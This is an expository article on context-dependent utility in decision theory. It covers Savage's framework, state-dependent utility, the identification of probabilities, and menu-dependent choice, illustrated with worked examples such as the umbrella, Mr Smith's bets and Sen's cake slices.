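# Context-dependent utility and the evaluation of acts in decision theory

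## Fixed utilities and the ways a context can enter

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. In its orthodox form, expected utility theory, each possible result of a choice has one number, its utility, and the agent should pick the option with the highest average utility, with each result weighted by its probability. A result has the same utility in every context. For example, a dry walk home has the same utility whatever the weather, whatever else the walker might have done, and however a friend described the choice to her.

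Accounts of context-dependent utility drop some part of the assumption that utilities are fixed. They allow the worth of an outcome, or the case for choosing an act, to shift with the state of the world, the other options on offer, the wording of the choice, the options passed over, or the act the agent expects to perform. Theorists disagree about whether such shifts are mistakes and whether they disappear once the outcomes are described in enough detail. The answers affect whether anyone could write down a utility function in advance and rely on it in every later situation.

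### Acts, states and outcomes

An act, or option, is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, that determines what each act leads to. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state, so formally an act is a function from states to outcomes. The menu is the set of options available in a particular choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The numbers in the cells are utilities.

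| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over the states *s*, of the probability of *s* times the utility of what *a* leads to in *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*(*s*))

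Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it.

This verdict depends on more than the order of the three outcomes. Suppose we keep the order but change the utilities to 8 for dry and unencumbered, 4 for dry but encumbered and 2 for wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Leaving it is now better, because getting wet is only a little worse than carrying an umbrella. A utility function must therefore represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which raises the question of where that information comes from.

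John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

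Their theorem, published in 1944, gives the conditions under which this always works. The agent's preferences must be complete (she can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A). They must be continuous, which means that for any three prospects in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. They must also satisfy independence, so that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

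That function is unique up to its unit and zero point. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves the represented preferences unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally well have utilities of 1, 4 and 5, since 4 is still three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. No outcome therefore has an absolute utility, and one person's 5 cannot be compared with another's. The theorem derives utilities from preferences, so the scale summarises coherent preferences and nobody has to consult it before choosing.

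Most real choices, unlike lotteries, don't come with probabilities attached. Leonard Savage, a statistician, dealt with this in 1954 by starting from preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. His set of acts includes every way of assigning outcomes to states, including constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. From preferences that satisfy his axioms, he derived a unique probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function, again unique up to unit and zero, for her desires. One of his axioms, state neutrality, requires that learning which state is actual not change how the agent ranks outcomes. In keeping with this axiom, his representation uses a single utility function for all states, which is why "dry but encumbered" has a 5 in both columns of the table.

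### What a single ranking implies for choice

A context-free utility function u assigns a number u(*x*) to each *x*, where *x* is an outcome or an option that leads to it for certain. An agent who maximises u picks the *x* with the highest u(*x*) from any menu she faces. So if she chooses an option from a large menu, she must still choose it when some of the other options are removed. An observer can check this condition, called contraction consistency, without knowing any of the utilities. The statistician Herman Chernoff formulated it in 1954, and it is now usually called property α, the name the economist Amartya Sen gave it.

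Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give short proofs in both directions for agents who always pick exactly one option. Suppose an agent chooses *x* from menu A because it ranks highest there, and a smaller menu B contains *x* and only other members of A. Since *x* ranks above every other option in A, it also ranks above every other option in B, so the agent still chooses *x*.

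If an agent's choices from a finite set of options obey contraction consistency, a single ranking predicts all of them. The ranking places her choice from the whole set first, her choice from the remaining options second, and so on. The highest-ranked member of any menu is an option she chose from a set containing the entire menu, so by contraction consistency she also chooses it from the menu. The condition is therefore an exact test for whether one ranking lies behind a pattern of choices. It is also fairly demanding. With three options, only six of the 24 ways of assigning a choice to every menu pass. When ties are possible, the test needs a second condition, which *Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) credits to Sen: if two options tie for best on a small menu, then on a larger menu either both are choices or neither is.

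However, contraction consistency detects only the influence of the menu. Someone whose valuations change with the weather or the wording of a question may satisfy it whenever the weather and wording stay the same.

### Where a context can enter

The utility of an outcome *x* can be written u(*x*; C), where C is any feature of the choice situation, beyond the outcome as ordinarily described, that may affect its evaluation. Context-free utility is the special case in which C makes no difference.

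In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) built a formal model close to this notation. Their agent faces a menu paired with a "frame", such as the order of names on a ballot or the option a retailer has ticked in advance. In one of their examples, an option gets a bonus, β, for being the default. Suppose *x* has utility 5, *y* has utility 6 and the bonus is 2. When *x* is the default, the agent keeps it because it has a total of 7 against 6 for *y*, and when *y* is the default, she keeps *y* because it has 8 against 5 for *x*. The options themselves are the same in both cases, but no single pair of numbers u(*x*) and u(*y*) would produce both choices.

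The example of the walker and her umbrella shows the other places where C can enter, the first of which is the state. The table gives "dry but encumbered" a utility of 5 in both rain and sunshine, but she may hardly notice the umbrella's weight when it is keeping her dry and resent it in sunshine. If the utility is 5 in rain and 2 in sunshine, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, and she should leave it at home after all.

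The menu matters if she would go without an umbrella when the stand holds only an ordinary one, but would take that same umbrella when an enormous golf umbrella beside it makes it look modest. Choosing this way violates contraction consistency. A description can also affect her preference when the menu stays the same. "Dry every day" and "a useless burden on four days out of ten" both accurately describe a policy of taking the umbrella, but she may view the policy more favorably under the first description.

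The value of an outcome may also depend on the alternatives forgone. Being wet after leaving an umbrella at home may be worse than being equally wet and owning no umbrella. The economist Maurice Allais described a famous pair of choices in 1953 that is often explained in this way. In the *Decision Theory* entry's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No fixed utilities for the three sums of money fit both preferences. People often explain their preferences by saying that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain $2,400 than when nothing was the most likely result either way.

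The last place a context can enter is the act itself, expected or chosen. The walker may know that she tends to reach for the umbrella on mornings when she has half-noticed the clouds. When she finds herself about to take it, she then has some reason to put the chance of rain above 0.6, which makes going without it look worse than it did a moment ago. In this case C affects the evaluation of the act by changing the probabilities, while the utilities of the outcomes stay the same. Utilities can change as well. If she has been picturing herself going out bareheaded, taking the umbrella may now feel like a small defeat.

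### Three claims about context

Arguing from cases like these that a utility function is the wrong tool involves three separate claims: that people's evaluations vary with context, that it can be rational for them to vary, and that no context-free function can represent them. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the next.

The best-supported possibility is that evaluations vary with context. Osborne and Rubinstein report online versions of some classic experiments, mostly with students. About 1,300 people answered each of two questions about cameras. One question offered camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) and camera B (rating 8.3, 9 megapixels), and respondents split 48% to 52%. The other added a third camera that was worse than B on both counts, and 30% chose A, 68% chose B and 2% chose the third camera. If everyone had a fixed ranking, adding an option could draw people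 away from A and B but could not move anyone to B. So unless the two groups of respondents differed a good deal, some people's rankings must have depended on the menu.

An experiment with roulette wheels shows the influence of wording. About 4,000 people chose between two wheels, and 51% preferred the first. The experimenters then listed the same wheels with some of the colours split in two, which made it obvious that the second was at least as good on every colour. With this listing, 93% preferred the second. A similar effect appears with losses. Asked to imagine that they had lost a $40 theatre ticket, 65% of respondents said they would buy another. Among people who imagined losing $40 in cash on the way to buy a ticket, 79% said they would still buy it, though the sums at stake are identical. These answers were hypothetical, so they don't show how large the effects are when real money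 changes hands, but they are hard to reconcile with one fixed ranking.

None of this makes the variation rational, and the roulette players seem simply to have misread the first pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), examples can likewise show that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without showing that an ideally rational agent could. Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They contrast it with a matchmaker's problem, where the best man for the match depends on who the woman is, so her identity is relevant and does not count as a frame.

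Other cases resemble the matchmaker's more than the roulette wheels. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a partygoer with two good friends who are on bad terms with each other. If one of the friends and an acquaintance invite her to their parties, she goes to the friend's. If the other friend invites her as well, she goes to the acquaintance's, because accepting either friend's invitation would offend the other. She violates contraction consistency, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

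One argument that the partygoer must have done something wrong is that anyone who violates the condition can be exploited. Suppose a person chooses *x* from a large menu and *y* from a smaller menu containing both. A trader lets her pay a little to exchange *x* for something on the smaller menu, and she takes *y*. He then offers her the larger menu, and she pays again to get *x* back. Osborne and Rubinstein, who set out the argument, add that it depends on the victim failing to notice, and leave readers to judge its force. It has very little force against the partygoer, because she minds the snub, and a trader who shuffles invitations back and forth is changing who gets snubbed.

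Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent by looking at the choices alone; one has to refer to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. *Rational choice* reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. It proposes that choices are rational if any result a person could reach through a series of decisions is among those she would have picked directly from everything the series could lead to. This standard does not imply contraction consistency.

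Whether a context-free function can represent a person's choices is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what counts as the same option. No u(*x*) fits the partygoer's choices if "going to the friend's party" is one option wherever it appears, but an ordinary ranking fits them if "going to the friend's party and snubbing the other friend" is a different option. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) accommodated such choices more formally, by introducing a notion of rationalisable choice that is conditional on norms. They were replying to the widespread view that the standard theory copes badly with norms.

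Some representation of a person's choices is nearly always available, which is a reason to be suspicious of such representations. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings an observer needs if each choice only has to be best according to one of them. With N options, N − 1 rankings are enough for any behaviour. As N grows, almost every possible pattern of choice needs that many, so an explanation with close to N − 1 rankings explains almost nothing. Two rankings and a simple rule for when each applies would explain more. Describing the options more finely carries the same risk. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers someone who prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*. The cycle disappears if the first *a* is redescribed as "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and the last as "*a* when the alternative is *c*".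 If options can always be redescribed in this way, the requirement that preferences be transitive rules nothing out.

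## When the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world

A person has state-dependent utility when the value she places on an outcome depends on the state of the world in which she gets it. For example, a walker may mind carrying an umbrella only when it is sunny. Such preferences are a problem for Savage's theory, which works only if each outcome has the same value in every state.

### Why Savage needs constant acts

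Savage starts from preferences among acts, so he needs constant acts to rank outcomes. Outcome *a* is at least as good as outcome *b* if the agent likes getting *a* in every state at least as much as getting *b* in every state.

Savage also uses constant acts to infer her beliefs. Suppose she prefers $100 to nothing, and we offer her a choice between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a certain horse wins. If she takes the first bet, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more probable than the horse winning. The inference is sound only if $100 is worth as much to her on a rainy day as after the horse has won.

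Savage included two postulates meant to keep the value of an outcome from depending on the state of the world. The third postulate, state neutrality, requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever happens, except in events where no outcome matters to her. The fourth requires her to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. His derivation of utilities also assumes, though he never stated this as a postulate, that every outcome, however specific, has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, call this the constant act assumption.

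Many of these acts are impossible. Setting out with a basket can lead to a dry picnic in an open field, but no act produces that outcome in a state where it rains. In Gaifman and Liu's example, a traveller chooses a plane over a train and finds the flight cancelled. "Arrived by plane at noon" can't be an outcome in that state, but the assumption requires an act that produces it there, or at least produces something equally good.

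Savage's illustrations have the same problem. In one, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. The cook can perhaps imagine such a miracle, but Gaifman and Liu object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real prospects.

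In another of Savage's examples, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and doesn't know whether her friends will choose a place to swim. Savage saw that owning a racket is worth more in some places than in others, so he proposed more specific outcomes, such as a refreshing swim with friends. But then the constant act for that outcome has to give her a refreshing swim in every state, even one where she is on a beach with a racket and no bathing suit. Outcomes described in enough detail to fix their value tend to be tied to particular states.

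The theory could replace the omelet with a sum of money that the cook values equally, since a sum such as $50 can be received in any state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, object that the theory's big attraction was its ability to evaluate things other than money and goods, and that converting everything into dollars first would lose this. Sums of money also need not have the same value in every state.

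### The trade-off between probability and utility

Suppose an agent gives each state *s* the probability p(*s*), and *x* has utility u(*s*, *x*) for her when she gets it in state *s*. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

Σ p(*s*) × u(*s*, *a*(*s*))

Now pick any other probabilities q(*s*) that are positive in the same states, and define new utilities to compensate:

v(*s*, *x*) = p(*s*) × u(*s*, *x*) / q(*s*)

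Multiplying v(*s*, *x*) by q(*s*) gives back p(*s*) × u(*s*, *x*), so each state contributes exactly what it did before:

Σ q(*s*) × v(*s*, *a*(*s*)) = Σ p(*s*) × u(*s*, *a*(*s*))

Every act has the same score under both descriptions of the agent, so both predict the same preferences. Those preferences depend only on the products of probability and utility, so an observer can't use them to determine whether the agent cares little about a prize in some state or thinks that state unlikely.

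If probabilities p and utility u represent an agent's preferences, so do other probabilities q, provided u is replaced by a utility v that multiplies u in each state *s* by p(*s*)/q(*s*). Savage avoids this ambiguity by using a single utility function for all states. If u doesn't vary with *s*, then v does, unless q equals p. Only one set of probabilities therefore goes with a state-independent utility, which is why his theorem gives unique probabilities. But they are unique only once we have settled which outcomes count as the same in different states.

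Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example in which each state is a different exchange rate between two currencies. Suppose a pound is worth $1 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. An agent is indifferent between receiving $1 if state 1 obtains and $1 if state 2 obtains, and the sums are small enough that twice as much money is twice as good.

If a dollar counts as the same outcome in both states, her indifference means that she considers the states equally probable, so state 1 has probability 1/2. If a pound counts as the same outcome instead, she is indifferent between the first bet, which pays £1, and the second, which pays only 50p. She must therefore consider state 2 twice as probable as state 1, which gives state 1 a probability of 1/3.

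| | Dollars constant | Pounds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of state 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of $1 in state 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of $1 in state 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability × utility, state 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability × utility, state 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An act that pays *m* dollars in state 1 and *n* dollars in state 2 scores (*m* + *n*)/2 on the first reckoning and (*m* + *n*)/3 on the second. The second score is always two thirds of the first, so the two differ only in unit, and no choice among acts of this kind could favour one reckoning over the other. Dollars may be the right currency to treat as constant in value for someone who shops in dollars, but that depends on what money does for her, which can't be inferred from her bets. If prices also differ between the two states, perhaps neither currency is constant in value.

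In a letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer wants to infer from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. In all four, *x* dollars have utility *x* if she lives.

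In the first case, her death would make him cautious, so *x* dollars would have utility √*x* instead of *x*. He thinks survival and death are equally likely. One bet pays if she lives and a spinner with five equal sectors stops on red, which has probability 1/10. Another pays if she dies. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the second is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of $9, the first is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the second is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. His preference between the bets reverses when the prize changes, so he seems to change his mind about which event is more likely, which violates the fourth postulate.

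Mr Smith might instead turn ascetic and dislike money if she died, so that *x* dollars would then have utility −*x*. If he gives her survival a probability of 2/3, he still prefers a dollar in every state to nothing, because its expected utility is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But a $1 bet on her death has expected utility −1/3, so he would rather bet on something impossible. If we inferred his beliefs from his bets, we would conclude that he considers an impossible event more probable than her death. This time he violates the third postulate and satisfies the fourth.

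An observer can at least tell from violations like these that something is wrong. But Mr Smith violates none of Savage's postulates if he would be so devastated by her death that nothing could matter to him afterwards. He is then indifferent to every prize he could win if she dies, so Savage's theory implies that he is certain she will live. The observer would also see no violation if Mr Smith would merely be downhearted and enjoy each dollar half as much. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die. A dollar if she lives is worth 1/2 to him and a dollar if she dies is worth 1/4, so a theory that treats the value of a dollar as constant assigns her survival a probability of 2/3.

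Baccelli concludes that we can infer very little about a person's beliefs from their preferences, even if those preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. If Mr Smith cares which prize he gets in some event, we can infer that he gives that event a probability above zero. But his bets don't establish that he thinks one event is more probable than another.

Someone who only wants to predict Mr Smith's bets can work with the products of his probabilities and utilities without separating the two. But in Baccelli's version of the example, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife may want his expert opinion before she agrees to it. She needs his probability separated from the effect of his grief on his utilities.

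The two columns of the table also lead to different predictions once a probability comes from outside. Suppose the agent with the two currencies learns, from a source she trusts completely, that the chance of state 1 is 1/2. If the dollar column describes her, she remains indifferent between the two dollar bets. If the pound column describes her, the bet on state 1 is now worth twice as much to her as the other.

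Attributing the wrong probabilities and utilities to someone could be expensive, even if they represent the person's present preferences correctly. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, which builds on earlier work by the economist Edi Karni, describes an insurer who makes this mistake about a client. When new information calls for a change of policy, the insurer may offer one that the client is willing to buy but that gives him the wrong incentives. Grant and Karni similarly warn that incentive contracts may lead an agent to act against the interests of whoever designed them.

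### Gaifman and Liu's two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu set out to remove the impossible acts. They argue that two constant acts are enough for any problem with finitely many options and outcomes, provided the agent prefers one to the other. The other information needed to determine an outcome's utility can come from acts that yield it only in states where it can occur.

They keep the first six of Savage's seven postulates. Besides the third and fourth, these are:

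- P1: preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- P2: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those shared outcomes make no difference to which act is better.
- P5: the agent prefers some constant act to another.
- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting a fixed outcome into either act on any one of them doesn't disturb the preference.

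Savage used the seventh postulate to extend his result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Gaifman and Liu confine themselves to simple acts, which have finitely many outcomes, though their 2015 method also covers some acts with a countable infinity of outcomes. Savage observed that a human lifespan, rounded to the nearest microsecond, has only finitely many possible lengths. But he resisted restricting his theory to simple acts, because the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that his system has a philosophical purpose, to explain what personal probability is, and that mathematical convenience is irrelevant to that purpose.

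Their construction begins with probability. The better constant act is c₁, and the worse one, which they think of as the status quo, is c₀. Event E is at least as probable as F if the agent likes "c₁ if E, otherwise c₀" at least as much as "c₁ if F, otherwise c₀". Savage's proof turns these comparisons into a unique numerical probability, μ. The proof needs only two constant acts for this, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had already noticed.

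To measure acts, let c₀ have utility 0 and c₁ utility 1. For any act *f* that is no better than c₁ and no worse than c₀, there is an event E such that the agent is indifferent between *f* and "c₁ if E, otherwise c₀". The utility U(*f*) is the probability of E. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries in a similar way, but here the probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs.

Finally, take an outcome *x* that can occur only within some event P. Form the act that yields *x* if P happens and c₀ otherwise, find its utility by the method just described, and divide by the probability of P:

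u(P, *x*) = U(*x* if P, otherwise c₀) / μ(P)

Suppose the cook gives the sixth egg a 0.8 chance of being good. He is indifferent between an act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and c₀ otherwise, and one that yields c₁ with probability 0.6 and c₀ otherwise. The omelet's utility is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and he hasn't had to value a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. He does have to consider an act that combines the omelet with the status quo, but Savage already assumed that an agent can combine any two acts in this way, and such an act is far easier to take seriously than an omelet that would require a miracle.

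We can now see why two constant acts suffice. Suppose an act yields *x* on event P and *y* on the remaining event Q, and both outcomes are between c₀ and c₁ in value. The agent can replace *x* with c₁ on part of P and c₀ on the rest, choosing the part so that she is indifferent to the change. She does the same with *y* on Q. By P2, the replacement on P doesn't affect which replacements on Q leave her indifferent. The final act yields only c₁ or c₀, and its probability of yielding c₁ is μ(P) × u(P, *x*) + μ(Q) × u(Q, *y*), the expected utility of the original act. If an outcome is better than c₁, we instead shrink the event on which she gets it until she is indifferent between the resulting act and c₁. If that event has probability 1/4, the outcome has a utility of 4.

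The 2018 paper removes another assumption, which Savage called peculiar. His proof requires that the union of any infinite sequence of events also be an event. He needed this to cut events in half. He split an event into two roughly equal parts and a leftover, then kept moving pieces of the leftover into the parts, at least halving the leftover each time. Some leftover may remain at every finite stage, so he took the union of infinitely many stages.

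Gaifman and Liu stop after finitely many steps instead. They divide an event into parts, divide the parts again, and shrink all the leftovers together until any *r* + 1 of the final parts are at least as probable as any *r* of them. Such partitions, with more and more parts, are enough to determine a unique probability. An event may then have no part with exactly half its probability, only parts as close to half as one likes, so utilities come from approximations. The agent needs only a countable collection of events, whereas Savage's proof requires at least as many events as there are real numbers.

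The title of the 2015 paper calls these utilities context-dependent, which could mean two things. The weaker meaning is that an outcome has a utility only relative to events in which it can occur. The stronger meaning is that the same outcome can have different utilities in different events, as hot soup might on a cold day and a warm one. Gaifman and Liu aren't quite consistent about which they mean. They write that the value depends only on the outcome wherever the event has a positive probability, but in a footnote they let it depend on the states in which the outcome occurs.

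Their construction permits the stronger meaning because it measures *x* on P without comparing it to *x* anywhere else. In 2018 they assigned one utility to each outcome, which requires the ratio in the formula to be the same whichever event we use. Savage's third postulate can't guarantee this equality for an outcome that has no corresponding constant act, so the equality seems to be a further assumption.

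The construction also does not settle what the agent believes. In the currency example, let c₀ be receiving nothing. If c₁ is a dollar, the method gives state 1 a probability of 1/2, and a pound then has utility 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If c₁ is a pound, the method gives state 1 a probability of 1/3. Gaifman and Liu reduce the number of outcomes we must treat as constant to two, but the probabilities still depend on which two we pick.

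### What Karni and Drèze add

If preferences among acts don't separate beliefs from desires, separating them requires other information. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work within Savage's framework. They accept that probabilities are not unique when utility depends on events, and offer economic reasons for selecting one set. In other work, they ask agents for information beyond their preferences among acts.

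The theorem in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* uses two sets of preferences. The first is over ordinary acts and reveals only the products of probability and utility. The second is over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome, such as "$50 and the operation has failed". These lotteries have stated probabilities, so the agent's preferences among them don't depend on her own beliefs and reveal how much she values each outcome in each state. If the two sets of preferences agree about what is better within any one state, dividing the products by the utilities yields the agent's probabilities for the states.

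This method works for the downhearted Mr Smith. An observer learns from his bets that a dollar paid if his wife lives is worth 1/2 to him, and a dollar paid if she dies is worth 1/4. When asked about the lotteries, he reports that an extra $2 if she has died is as good as an extra $1 if she has lived. A dollar therefore has utility 1 if she lives and 1/2 if she dies. Dividing the value of each bet by the corresponding utility (1/2 by 1, and 1/4 by 1/2) gives a probability of 1/2 for each state, which matches his beliefs.

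*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* defends this kind of answer. It argues that when the probabilities from Karni and Schmeidler's axioms differ from those of the classic theory, Karni and Schmeidler's correctly represent the agent's beliefs, even if her preferences look state-independent. It also criticises an earlier system, which Karni and Schmeidler built with Karl Vind, because the result depended on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so was not unique.

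One drawback is that the second set of preferences has no clear connection to choice. Nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between a lottery in which his wife dies with probability 0.3 and one in which she dies with probability 0.9. He can say which he would prefer, but then the observer is relying on his word, which Savage's method was supposed to avoid. Another drawback is that the lotteries use stated probabilities, whereas Savage took none for granted. Baccelli thinks that every complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices in some way. Even this solution doesn't fully recover the devastated husband's beliefs, although it does show whether he ignores prizes in some event because he thinks it impossible or because he would no longer care about them.

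Jacques Drèze, another economist, looked for the missing information in agents' ability to influence the events they bet on. His example was an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If he stands to win $100 by missing, he may miss on purpose. Economists call this moral hazard, and it normally makes beliefs harder to infer. But influence over events also limits how far probability and utility can be traded off against each other.

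*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a manager who can give an employee any chance of promotion from 1/4 to 3/4. An observer who wants to represent the manager's preferences with different probabilities and utilities must multiply her probability of the employee's promotion by some number *j* and her probability of no promotion by some number *k*, then divide the corresponding utilities by the same numbers. If the chance of promotion were fixed, the observer could choose *j* and *k* almost freely. But the same two numbers must work for every chance she can bring about, and the rescaled probabilities must have the same total each time, or the comparison between her possible actions would change. So *j*/4 + 3*k*/4 must equal 3*j*/4 + *k*/4, which is true only if *j* = *k*, and the observer can no longer offset a change in her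 relative probabilities with a change in her utilities.

The method works only for events whose probabilities the agent can influence. If the manager can't change the probability of a third event, the observer can give that event a different multiplier, and the trade-off returns for it. Mr Smith has no influence over the operation, so the method doesn't help in his case. Drèze also takes some probabilities as given, since the prizes in his framework are lotteries with known chances, and he assumes that the actions themselves don't make the agent worse off. He and Karni have both claimed that influence over events is enough to solve the problem of state-dependent utility, but Baccelli argues that in general it isn't.

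Karni's own version of this approach takes no probabilities as given and allows some actions to be more trouble than others. Instead, it requires the observer to see which action the agent takes. An insurer, for example, might have to watch how carefully a client guards against fire, which economists who study moral hazard usually assume is impossible or too expensive.

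## When preferences depend on the menu or on who chooses

Amartya Sen gave examples of sensible people who choose an option from a large menu but not when some of the other options are removed. They violate contraction consistency because they care about what else is on offer or about who does the choosing.

### The second-largest slice

In an example of Sen's, a guest at a college tea party would like plenty of cake but doesn't want to look greedy, so he always takes the second-largest slice.

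| Slices on the plate | Slice he takes |
|---|---|
| 80 g, 120 g | 80 g |
| 80 g, 120 g, 160 g | 120 g |

Suppose a man chooses a 120 g slice from a plate of three, but takes an 80 g slice from a plate that holds only those two slices. Both slices were also on the plate of three, so contraction consistency requires him to choose the 120 g slice again. No utility function for slices can produce both choices, because it would have to rank 120 g above 80 g for the first and 80 g above 120 g for the second.

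Two statements can contradict each other, but taking one slice from one plate and a different slice from another is not in itself a contradiction. Whether the guest made a mistake depends on what he wants. If he wants as much cake as possible, he made a mistake with the plate of two. If he wants as much as possible without taking the largest slice, he made no mistake, and taking the 120 g slice from both plates, as contraction consistency requires, would have been one. This is why Sen called the idea of purely internal consistency confused.

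Consistent choices can also serve a person badly. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who, through a mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that makes him least happy. A single ranking explains all his choices, but that ranking is the reverse of his real one.

Menu dependence can also have an ethical basis. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, illustrate this with a bargaining example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. An arbitrator divides benefits between two parties. Suppose each could get at most 10 units, and the arbitrator gives them 5 each. If the first party's maximum then falls to 5, the original settlement gives that party its maximum but leaves the second 5 short. The arbitrator may therefore move to a settlement of 4 and 6, so that both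 give something up. Both settlements were available before and after the change, so this move violates contraction consistency. The arbitrator judges each settlement by comparing it with what else was possible, and some theories of how to score acts use the same kind of comparison.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen (1993) extended the theorem without requiring society's choices to be internally consistent, so giving up consistency does not by itself avoid Arrow's result.

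An observer who sees only the guest's choices will struggle to explain them. Kalai and colleagues count how many rankings are needed to explain a pattern of choices. By their method, always taking the second-best of N options requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, so sixteen slices require four. But an observer who knows that the options are slices of cake can explain the same choices with only the slices' order of size and the rule about avoiding the largest.

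The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists three grounds on which Sen contested contraction consistency. People may value an option for its position among the others, as the guest does. They may learn something about an option from the rest of the menu. They may also value an option because they are free to reject it. For example, a hunger striker who could have a proper meal, thin gruel or nothing may choose nothing. If her jailers withdraw the meal, she may take the gruel, because refusing only gruel would be a weak protest.

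### When the menu carries information

Luce and Raiffa also described a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant who can order steak or fish. She likes steak only if the kitchen knows how to cook it. Suppose good steak has a utility of 10, bad steak 2 and fish 6, and she gives the restaurant a 0.3 chance of being good. The steak has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she orders fish.

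The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. In her experience only good restaurants serve these, so she raises her probability that the restaurant is good to 0.9. The steak now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and she changes her order to steak. She has violated contraction consistency, since she chooses steak from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.

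The diner's utilities for good steak, bad steak and fish stayed the same. Ordering steak was an act with two possible outcomes, not an outcome itself, and the new dishes changed the probabilities of those outcomes. A context-free utility function can represent her preferences, provided it applies to the outcomes and not to the names on the menu.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate cases like hers from those in which the criterion itself depends on the menu. What makes a steak good doesn't depend on the other dishes, but which slice of cake is the largest depends on the other slices. If the customer had worked in the kitchen, the frog's legs would therefore make no difference to her, while the guest could know everything about the cake and still avoid the largest slice.

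The same pattern can have either explanation. Kalai and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's observation that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine on a list. Someone who does this because she thinks the cheapest wine is undrinkable would stop if she tried it and liked it, but someone who wants to avoid looking stingy might still order the second-cheapest.

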